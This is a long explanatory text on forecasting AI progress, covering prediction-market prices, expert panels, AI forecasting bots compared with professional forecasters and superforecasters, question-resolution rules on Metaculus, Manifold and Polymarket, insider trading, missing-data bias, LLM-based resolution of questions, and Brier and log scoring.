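If every trader in a prediction market bets to maximize the long-run growth of their money, the price settles at the average of their probabilities, weighted by how much money each has. Five traders with equal funds and the forecasts above would produce a price of 66 cents. If the trader who forecast 90% had as much money as the other four combined, the price would be 75 cents.

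A market automatically gives more influence to people whose past forecasts were accurate, because their winnings let them stake more. People who got their money elsewhere can have the same influence. In a market with few traders, the latest price may reflect one person's purchase, with nobody else interested in correcting it.

Prices are also less reliable for distant events. A buyer who pays 95 cents for a contract that returns a dollar in five years earns about 1% a year, often less than a savings account pays. Unless the site pays interest on the stake, even people certain the event will happen have little reason to buy, so the price can remain too low. This affects many questions about general AI.

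### The LEAP panel

When the Forecasting Research Institute released the first LEAP results in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy or at think tanks. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to survey them repeatedly over three years.

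Asking the same people again makes changes easier to interpret. When the Community Prediction for an AI milestone moves by two years, forecasters may have changed their minds, or new forecasters may have joined. On a stable panel, a change of mind is much the more likely explanation, although some members will drop out.

The panel median weights every expert equally, whatever their track record. It also depends on the mix of professions, and policy specialists make up 35% of this panel. A panel with more industry staff might well give a different median, even if its members were no more or less accurate.

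For numbers and dates, a panel's median can hide disagreement. Suppose three experts forecast METR's time horizon at the end of next year, with 25–75% ranges of 8–12, 18–22 and 38–42 hours. Taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends gives a range of 18–22 hours, which makes the group look confident. On numeric questions, Metaculus instead averages the forecasters' whole distributions. Here that would give a range of about 12–38 hours, which better reflects the group's disagreement.

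### Small crowds and self-selected ones

Averaging more people's forecasts cancels out their individual errors, but leaves the errors they share. Suppose each person's own error is typically 20 percentage points, and everyone is also 10 points too high because they read the same sources. The average of 25 people would have a typical error of about 10.8 points, compared with 10.0 for 400 people.

This may help explain why crowd size seems to matter only modestly on Metaculus. A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found a correlation of only −0.08 between a question's number of forecasters and its Brier score, and part of that small effect could be due to popular questions being easier. But two or three enthusiasts can still easily move a figure based on 22 people, like the Community Prediction for FrontierMath in 2025.

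Self-selection is the larger problem for AI questions, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take part in AI forecasting, as the respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey suggest. A panel reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since an expert who thinks AI is overrated may decline to answer surveys about it for three years, and none of the methods above can correct for people who never answered.

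### Bots against professional forecasters

AI systems now forecast many of the same questions. Metaculus leaves them out of the Community Prediction by default and tests them in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. The entrants, called bots, search for news about a question, give it to one or more language models and usually combine several answers. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026, when 173 bots took part and independent developers competed for $50,000.

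Metaculus released the questions two hours apart and left each open to the bots for 90 minutes. Of the 327 questions, 297 produced scores. Ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters, whom the company selects for their track records and clear reasoning, also forecast a random sample of the questions, which provided 99 usable comparisons. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

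To form a bot team, Metaculus took the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer. Choosing them by the shared questions would have favored bots that had been lucky on exactly those. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and compared the results. When a question resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability).

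If the professionals gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave 79%, the bots score about −1.3, which is close to their average in spring 2026. If the bots gave 65.5%, they score −20, which is close to their average in the second quarter of 2025.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
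| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The bots could still be several points ahead or behind. The change since spring is not evidence of further progress (p = 0.784), but the improvement since 2025 is far too large to be explained by luck.

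In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which the average doesn't show. With logarithmic scoring, a few questions can greatly affect the result. If the professionals give a 5% chance to something that happens and the bots give it 15%, the bots gain 110 points, enough to cancel 88 losses of 1.25 points each.

Individual professionals also remain hard for bots to beat. In summer, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Some of the bot team's success comes from combining forecasts. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

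Larger teams of bots did worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. In Metaculus' human crowd, by contrast, removing the weakest forecasters did not help. The larger bot teams probably did worse because many of the bots ran weaker models and because bots built on the same few models make similar mistakes, which averaging can't cancel.

Better software around the models accounts for some of the progress. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search for news once, run a fixed prompt (about 30 lines) five times and combine the answers. One of these bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, the best of them came 18th out of 173. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus' research from May, estimated that good software around a model was worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

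### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench. As of October 2025, it gave AI systems 500 yes/no questions every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Half the questions came from data series such as stock prices and counts of riots, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

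Superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024 and have not supplied new forecasts since. Newer models answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for the questions' difficulty. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison relied on older models that shared questions with each. The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks similarly, and errors can build up from one link to the next.

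In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best of these (one-sided p = 0.41) came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

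Good Judgment objected within weeks. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial stake in the answer. Its response, *Not So Fast*, argues that the institute compared improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Earlier research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals.

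This is a good objection to the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that AI has come close to top human performance, because the professionals in FutureEval answered current questions and could talk to each other. Good Judgment cited Metaculus' earlier finding that professionals led by a large margin, but the spring results, published on September 2, showed that they no longer did.

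Good Judgment's complaint about copying is harder to answer because ForecastBench shows tournament entrants the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the leaderboard in August and found that 442 of 527 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it after correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system could therefore get near the superforecasters on market questions by repeating the price, so matching them on those questions is weak evidence of independent judgment when entrants can see the price.

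The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. This should fix the problem of the old baseline, but Good Judgment expects the other problems to remain if the design stays the same.

### How the parity projections turned out

These results also test trend extrapolation. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation projected parity in November 2026. They also noted that the election forecaster Nate Silver had predicted parity in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted it in one or two.

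| What was projected | Projected date of parity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, all questions | November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) | Probable parity announced in July 2026 |
| ForecastBench, data series | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| ForecastBench, market questions | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | An AI system ranked above superforecasters by July 2026 |
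| FutureEval, bots with a single prompt | June 2027 | Still open |

The overall projection was about four months late, a small error for a forecast made nine months before the announcement. Oddly, the projected date was later than the dates for both halves of the benchmark, possibly because different models led on the two halves and no single model matched the leader on both.

The result deserves only moderate credit. The interval was 25 months wide, and the systems that reached parity differed in design from those in the trend. The October models had basic prompts and no access to news, whereas Cassi's system searches for current information and combines several models. The institute opened its tournament to such entrants when it published the projection. "Parity" also meant that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy, which is easier to achieve than a better score. Metaculus' bots had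 already met that standard in the fourth quarter of 2024, when the interval for the difference in scores just included zero, but they lost heavily in the next two tournaments.

The other projection, in *AI forecasting in 2026*, extended the scores of simple bots running a single prompt. The best of these was about 16 points behind the professionals, and a straight line put it level with them around June 2027. That date could still be right for simple bots, but it was more than a year late as an estimate of when any AI system would draw level. The bot team had almost done so in the spring tournament, which ended before the projection appeared. The summary did warn that good software could bring the date forward. Subtracting the nine months that such software was worth would have given September 2026.

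### Where AI forecasters are untested

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months, and few of them are about AI. The 99 shared questions in the spring tournament came from a pool spanning 17 categories. If they were evenly spread, each category would have about six questions, far too few to show whether bots forecast AI progress as well as they forecast oil prices.

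In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people at forecasting on ordinary questions, but argues that both have repeatedly underestimated AI. For example, in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander says proved too low. A single example proves little, and some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that AI is a special case. But if people and bots rely on the same history of slower progress, they will err in the same direction, and combining their forecasts won't remove the error.

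AI systems also have trouble with conditional forecasts. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the task. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought current systems were still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

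Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can rerun 2027 with and without a new AI law. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasting. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to measure the decision's true effect. They can use such games to test whether a system confuses cause with correlation, but not how well it predicts the behavior of legislatures or AI companies.

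A more basic problem with long-range forecasts is that developers replace their AI models every few months, so by the time a forecast for 2035 resolves, nobody will be using the system that made it. A good record on three-month questions is some evidence of skill over longer periods, but forecasts of general AI depend on assumptions that short-term questions seldom test.

Little is known about questions with sparse data either. ForecastBench's data questions have long series, which suit a program that can quickly calculate how often something has happened before. Good Judgment points out that its clients more often ask about new situations with little data. Many questions about AI are similar, because the data series are short and their methods change.

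de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes more practical flaws. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the open Metaculus Cup in spring 2026. He says bots are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make. They also struggle with web pages that rely on JavaScript, a handicap on any question whose resolution source is an interactive chart.

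### Automated question writing

Bots can answer questions much faster than people can write them, so platforms have started to automate the writing. The simplest method is a template. ForecastBench produces 250 questions for each round by using data series to fill in the blanks of sentences such as "Will this figure have increased by this date?" Metaculus's MiniBench competition also uses automatically generated questions, with short deadlines. Bots write questions for themselves too, as when Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones before it searches for information.

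Template questions take little effort to write, and their answers come directly from the data, but many are not very informative. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later. The world record in any one event is rarely broken in a given month, so a forecaster who knows nothing about swimming would do nearly as well as an expert.

There is little public evidence on the quality of automatically written questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 54% of bot makers surveyed said MiniBench was valuable for improving their bots. That makes it useful for practice, but doesn't show that its questions are clear or important. Metaculus still relied on human writers for the main FutureEval questions in that period. Those questions provide an imperfect standard for comparison, since Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 (9%) in spring 2026, cancelling them without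 scoring anybody. A fair test would give human and automatic questions to the same reviewers and compare how many were ambiguous, how many had to be annulled and how well they separated good forecasters from bad ones.

Templates are especially limited for AI. A program could easily generate a question about whether METR's longest time horizon will be higher in three months. But that record can fall only if METR revises it, so the answer would depend mostly on when companies release new models and how quickly METR tests them. Most of the work in the sample question about an eight-hour horizon went into clauses on previews, revisions and a possible new task suite, which a template would include only if its author had thought of them.

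## Resolving questions and handling disputed outcomes

Question writers can't anticipate everything that might happen before the deadline. When the criteria don't clearly cover the outcome, somebody has to decide whether to interpret them, replace the source or cancel the question, and who makes that decision varies by platform.

### How Metaculus decides

Metaculus administrators follow the written resolution criteria whenever possible, and these override any conflicting text in the background section. If the named source has shut down or become inadequate, administrators look for an equivalent, unless the question says otherwise. For a few questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more people to decide the outcome.

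A Metaculus forecaster who thinks that a question's criteria are unclear, or that its resolution is wrong, can tag the administrators in a comment. Problems are best raised early, because once a question has closed, Metaculus requires stronger evidence for any problem that nobody raised while it was open. This makes it harder for forecasters to wait for the outcome and then argue for whichever reading helps them. Administrators can change a resolution if they find that it was wrong given what was known at the time.

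A question goes unscored if it resolves as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled". "Ambiguous" means that what happened is unclear, for example because credible reports conflict about whether a company finished training a model by the deadline. "Annulled" means that the facts are clear but the question is flawed, perhaps because it relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. Before Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, it called both cases "Ambiguous". A forecaster who gave 95% to what probably happened gets no credit when a question goes unscored, and one who gave it 5% avoids a heavy penalty.

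Metaculus may also annul a question that has no realistic way to resolve No. Suppose a question asks whether any company has secretly trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. A leak could prove that one had, but nothing could prove that none had, so the question would either resolve Yes or go unscored. Someone who thought such a model unlikely would still have an incentive to forecast 99.9%, because their forecast would be scored only if the question resolved Yes.

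### How Manifold and Polymarket decide

On Manifold, a play-money prediction platform, the creator of a market normally resolves it. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify vague criteria and not exploit technicalities. If a creator has not bet, commented or made a market for two weeks, a moderator may resolve any of their markets that has an obvious answer. If the creator is active, the moderator should usually contact them first and wait a day. When the criteria are unclear and the creator doesn't respond, three moderators must agree unanimously on an answer. Otherwise they resolve the market "N/A", which cancels the bets.

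Traders on Manifold can appeal a creator's decision to the moderators, who can overturn it only if it is plainly wrong. A decision that can be defended, "even if poorly", stands. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous resolution gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. Moderators can cancel or correct fraudulent resolutions and report the creator for a possible fine or ban. These rules favor creators over traders, which is easier to accept when nobody can lose real money.

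Polymarket uses real money and lets anyone propose the outcome. The proposer posts a bond, typically $750, and anyone else can challenge the proposal within two hours by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final. A challenge leads to a new proposal. If someone challenges that too, both sides can submit evidence for a day or two before holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer. According to Polymarket, disputed markets take four to six days to resolve.

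This procedure is fast, but it relies on someone noticing a mistake within two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* illustrates this with a market on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers that resolved incorrectly. Polymarket can also publish a clarification after trading has begun, as long as it doesn't change the basic intent of the question. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* describes clarifications as the main way the company now shapes outcomes, because voters usually treat them as authoritative. Polymarket therefore has more influence over disputed markets than the voting procedure suggests.

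Markets on AI often have mechanical rules to prevent such disputes. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* reproduces the rules of a 2025 market that used Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of AI answers. The company with the highest score at noon Eastern time on November 30 would win. If Google and xAI had tied, Google would have won because its name comes first alphabetically. By June 2026, according to Polymarket Explorer, the rules of a similar Polymarket market also covered what would happen if the leaderboard was offline. Such rules make the winner easy to determine, but they can make the meaning of "best" somewhat arbitrary.

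Two platforms can also resolve the same event differently. In early 2026, traders argued over whether Cardi B's dancing onstage at the Super Bowl counted as a performance. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket decided it did, while Kalshi avoided the question and essentially gave refunds. Comparing two platforms' accuracy therefore requires first checking that they resolved the shared questions the same way.

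### When the source changes

AI Digest's 2025 survey included four questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which at the time rated models from "low" to "critical" on four kinds of risk. One was whether OpenAI would report a score of "high" or above for persuasion by the end of the year. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework and dropped persuasion, which it said it would handle through other policies and misuse investigations. The survey's organizers voided the question.

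They could have resolved the question No, since OpenAI had not reported a "high" score by the deadline. Voiding it was probably better, because most respondents were presumably thinking about how persuasive AI would become, not whether OpenAI would keep the persuasion category. But anyone who gave a low probability because they expected OpenAI to drop the category got no credit for being right.

The same change affected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve this question as ambiguous too, because the new framework tracked those risks differently. It eventually resolved Yes because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard of giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. A respondent who had given the median answer of 30% therefore received a Brier score of 0.49 instead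 of no score. The reversal did not affect anyone's forecast, since the survey had closed in January. On a platform where people can update their forecasts, it would have penalized those who stopped updating after hearing in May that the question would be voided.

### When the measurement is partial or changes later

Another survey question was about the best average score on "the original 7" RE-Bench tasks, where 1 is the level of an expert's reference solution. It resolved at 1.13, based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on only five of the tasks. The other two could have moved the result in either direction. An average of 0.6 on them would have made the overall score 0.98, just below the reference solution, while an average of 1.5 would have made it 1.24.

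The question was about the best score by any model, but nobody had evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were both available before the deadline. Their scores could have raised the result but not lowered it, and Epoch AI thinks they might well have beaten Gemini.

After Epoch AI published its review, the survey's OSWorld result changed from 66.3% to 72.6%. This doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%, from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. It also moved the best AI's score from below the computer science students' 72.4% to just above it. But that comparison is unreliable because a July 2025 update altered most of the benchmark's tasks, and about 10% of tasks depend on live web pages. Correcting a misread score does not make results from different versions of a benchmark comparable.

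### When a quantity has two definitions

AI developers that sell through partners can count the same sales in two ways. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company passes $80 on to the developer. The developer can count either the full $100 as revenue or only the $80 it receives.

If a developer's annualized revenue is $12 billion by the first method and $9 billion by the second, a question about whether it will exceed $10 billion could resolve either way. The question writer has to specify how to count partners' sales, because both figures could qualify as "annualized revenue" and appear in credible news reports.

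Adding up several companies' revenue makes this worse, because the total can mix the two methods. AI Digest's survey asked for the combined "publicly reported" annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. After the survey closed, xAI acquired the social network X, whose revenue had little to do with AI models. Binksmith and colleagues said they would estimate xAI's AI revenue instead. This was sensible, but it meant part of the answer would be their own estimate rather than a reported figure. xAI was by far the smallest of the three companies when the survey opened, so the estimate probably had little effect on the final total of $30.4 billion.

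### When nobody runs the test

An AI may be able to pass a test that nobody has given it, as with the untried Atari test in the "weakly general AI" question. In May 2025, nobody had published a score for OpenAI's o3 on Cybench, the hacking benchmark. On OpenAI's own hacking exercises, o3 had scored 58% and its predecessor, o1, had scored 23%, so o3 would very likely beat o1 on Cybench too. If testing had stopped then, the benchmark would have shown no progress even though models had improved.

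Resolvers can also miss a test that somebody has run. The survey's organizers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. A US government institute had already measured o1 at 45%, but the organizers did not know this while the survey was open. Other developers eventually tested newer models, and the question resolved at 82%.

A question, like the sample one about METR's time horizon, can resolve No if a result is missing. Waiting for a late result can measure capability better, as long as the model existed by the deadline. But a company might then test its model only if it expected a good score.

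### Scores that companies choose to publish

AI companies decide which benchmarks to run, which settings to use and whether to announce the results. Many respondents to the 2025 survey thought companies would hesitate to publish high Cybench scores because these might attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this expectation is one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low.

A developer's test settings are easier to check than its motives. OpenAI's early 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified counted the best of five attempts, according to Binksmith and colleagues, who rejected it because the question allowed only one attempt. On FrontierMath, the starting figure for o3 was about 24% in OpenAI's testing, while Epoch AI's highest figure for the model was 18.7%. By the end of 2025, the best score was about 17 points above OpenAI's figure and 22 points above Epoch AI's.

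OpenAI's access to most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions is a separate concern. Comparing its scores on the 50 held-back problems with its scores on the rest could reveal an unfair advantage, but only a large one. If a model's true success rate is 40%, its score on 50 problems will commonly vary by about seven points by chance. Even if the two sets are equally difficult, the gap between their scores would have to be around 15 points to be convincing. Access also doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Still, for a question about which company will lead on FrontierMath, a result on the held-back problems is better evidence than a result on the full set.

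The difference between company and outside scores led to a dispute on Manifold. Its first market on the 2025 FrontierMath question resolved to "above 30%" after OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 32% when run with the company's own software. One trader objected that this was more than double Epoch AI's score for the same model. He compared OpenAI's result to the best of ten attempts at the SAT, taken with unlimited time and internet access.

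Another trader replied that the criteria allowed extra software and repeated attempts, as long as the system chose its final answer without seeing the solution. He saw no evidence that OpenAI had broken that rule, but admitted that Manifold would probably have to reverse the resolution if AI Digest rejected the score. Lifland, who resolved the survey for AI Digest, had the final say.

The second trader's reading of the rules was reasonable, but the rules also capped the cost of computing. Outsiders couldn't easily check that cost for a company's internal test, which is why AI Digest had already marked o3's 24% as unconfirmed. The survey used Epoch AI's measurement of 40.7%, so the first market had the right answer whichever trader was correct. Manifold resolved the replacement market on February 12, six weeks after the deadline. If the best independent score had been 28%, people could have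 lost their bets because of a computing cost that only OpenAI knew.

### Insiders on prediction markets

Employees of AI companies may know a product's launch date or a model's test results before the public does. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee after investigating their activity on Polymarket and other prediction markets. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told staff that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information" in connection with the markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

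Insider trading may have been more widespread. An analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency accounts, on events including the launches of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Gizmodo reports that within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT browser in 2025, 13 accounts with no earlier activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, an average of nearly $24,000 each, which is a lot for a first bet. However, one person can own several accounts, and a convincing rumor could have attracted new traders, so the pattern doesn't prove that all 13 accounts belonged to insiders. No public evidence connects the fired employee to them.

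The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in May 2026 that a Google software engineer had been charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to see search data, then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4, 2025. His profit was about $1.2 million.

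The markets were about Google's list of the year's most searched people, not AI. One of the engineer's bets was that the singer D4vd would come first, an outcome most traders had given a probability near zero, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Google put the engineer on leave and said it had cooperated with the investigation. The charges remain allegations, but an employee could profit in the way alleged from any market about their company's unpublished figures, including benchmark scores.

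Insider trading usually makes prices more accurate, and Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the site for giving people a financial incentive to "divulge information to the market". This helps someone who wants to know tomorrow's launch date, but it makes the market's record a poor measure of how well the public can predict AI. If an employee's buying raises a price from 20% to 95% the day before a launch, the final price looks like excellent foresight. Scoring the price from a month earlier avoids much of this problem. An employee who can influence the event is more worrying, because they might delay a launch to win a bet. No public evidence shows that anyone at an AI company has done this.

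### How missing answers distort the record

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with forecasting periods ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions (62%) had resolved unambiguously. Any measure of the forecasts' accuracy at that time left out the other 42.

Missing questions are rarely a random sample, so leaving them out can bias the result as well as make it less precise. Suppose a platform opens 100 questions at the start of 2020, each on whether AI will reach a different milestone before 2030. Forecasters give every milestone a 50% chance, and 50 of them happen, spread evenly over the decade. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But at the start of 2025, 25 questions have resolved yes and the other 75 are still open, so the forecasts look too low if only resolved questions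 are counted.

| Date | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Still open | Yes as a share of resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 100% |
| End of 2029 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Judging by the questions resolved by the end of 2024, forecasters appear to have badly underestimated AI, because a question can resolve Yes as soon as a milestone is reached but can't resolve No until its deadline. An analyst can avoid this bias by including only questions whose deadlines have passed, regardless of when they resolved.

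Questions with a fixed resolution date, such as the best benchmark score on January 1, have less of this problem, but those with the longest forecasting periods are still missing from an early record. Most of the Metaculus questions that had resolved by June 2023 came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about how well the same forecasters anticipated later developments.

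Annulments can also depend on the outcome. If models saturate a benchmark sooner than expected, its maintainers may stop updating the leaderboard. A platform might then annul questions about that benchmark, removing the cases where progress surprised people.

An analyst can calculate how much the unresolved questions might matter. Suppose forecasters had underestimated progress on 35 of the tournament's 69 resolved questions, or about half. If they had overestimated it on all 42 unresolved questions, the share they underestimated across the whole tournament would be 32%. If they had underestimated it on all 42, the share would be 69%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range is too wide to support a confident conclusion from the resolved questions alone.

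### Letting language models resolve questions

Checking outcomes takes time, which is one reason for the delays. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting and research tools, tested whether AI could check them. Their system had generated 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, mostly on politics, economics, law and international affairs. AI agents with internet access resolved the questions in January 2026.

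Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question separately, one of them with a different prompt. The system used their answer if all three agreed. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also answered as a tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five.

To measure the error rate, an expert forecaster carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions. The system had made four errors: it resolved one Yes question as No, resolved one No question as Yes, and answered two questions that it should have annulled. After a standard adjustment for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The system did far better than always answering No, which would have been right about 70% of the time.

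The system was much worse at recognizing failed questions. The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed to be annulled, and the system caught only one of them. Without the tiebreaker, it would not have annulled any of the 1,499, because the Gemini agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. This matters for AI questions, which often fail because a source has changed or a test is missing.

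Agents also had trouble proving that something had not happened. On a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, the Gemini agents found no news reports of it and answered incorrectly. The correct answer was in an official database they had not searched properly. The agents also struggled with long PDF documents and, like forecasting bots, with interactive web pages.

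The choice of model can matter a lot, as it did for a question about whether a US government website had listed any grant awards between two dates. Gemini relied on the "last updated" date on the current page. Opus 4.5, depending on its prompt, either recognized that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies from the right period.

The error rate on ordinary platform questions may be higher than the measured rate. The system started with 14,073 candidate questions and kept only those that other agents rated as clear and almost certain to be resolvable. Questions written by people are not filtered for ease of automatic resolution. However, models have improved considerably since January 2026, so a current system would probably make fewer mistakes on the same set.

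Even a small rate of resolution errors can distort scores. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to the correct answer every time, for a Brier score of 0.01. If the resolver reverses 2% of the outcomes, the score rises to 0.026. Rankings are less affected, because a wrong resolution usually hurts all good forecasters on that question.

The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance, so checking all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours. People could instead check every question where the agents' answers differ and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because agents running the same model can make the same mistake. For questions about AI companies, it would also be wise to use models from several developers, so that a judgment about whether Google has the best model doesn't depend on Gemini alone.

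### A checklist for resolvers

1. Read the original criteria and any later clarifications before looking up the answer.
2. Save a dated copy of the evidence, since web pages and leaderboards change.
3. Check the model, the benchmark version, the number of attempts and who ran the test.
4. List any missing tasks or untested models, and work out whether they could change the answer.
5. If the source has changed, look for an equivalent that measures the same thing. Annul the question if there isn't one.
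6. For revenue and similar figures, find out what the number includes.
7. Disclose any bets, forecasts or payments that give you an interest in the outcome, and let someone else decide if you have one.
8. Publish your reasons, allow time for objections and state whether later revisions will count.
9. Keep annulled and overdue questions in the public record, with an explanation for each.

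## Scoring forecasts and testing calibration on Metaculus's AI questions

If a question resolves No, a forecaster who said 95% was more wrong than one who said 70%, and a scoring rule measures by how much. The same crowd can look skilled or mediocre depending on which rule is used and when it is applied, and much of the argument about Metaculus's record on AI has been about those choices.

### Brier scores and log scores

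As a formula, the Brier score for a yes/no question is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of Yes, and o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a correct forecast of 100% and negative for anything less. Analysts often flip the sign so that lower is better, as with the Brier score, and call the result the log loss.

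| Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log loss if Yes | Log loss if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

If the event doesn't happen, the 95% forecast has a Brier score nearly twice as high as the 70% forecast, and a log loss two and a half times as high. The rules differ most near certainty. When an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.02 to the Brier score, which can't exceed 1, but adds 2.3 to the log loss, which has no upper limit.

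Metaculus uses log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with serious consequences, and the Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% forecast of such an event from a 0.1% forecast. The disadvantage of log scores is that one confident mistake can outweigh a long run of good forecasts.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. To see why, suppose someone believes an event has probability q but reports p. They expect a Brier score of

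q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second term is zero only if p equals q. So someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.27 if they report 95%.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected log loss is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the expected loss is lowest. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected loss of 0.61 when reporting 70%, compared with 0.93 when reporting 95%.

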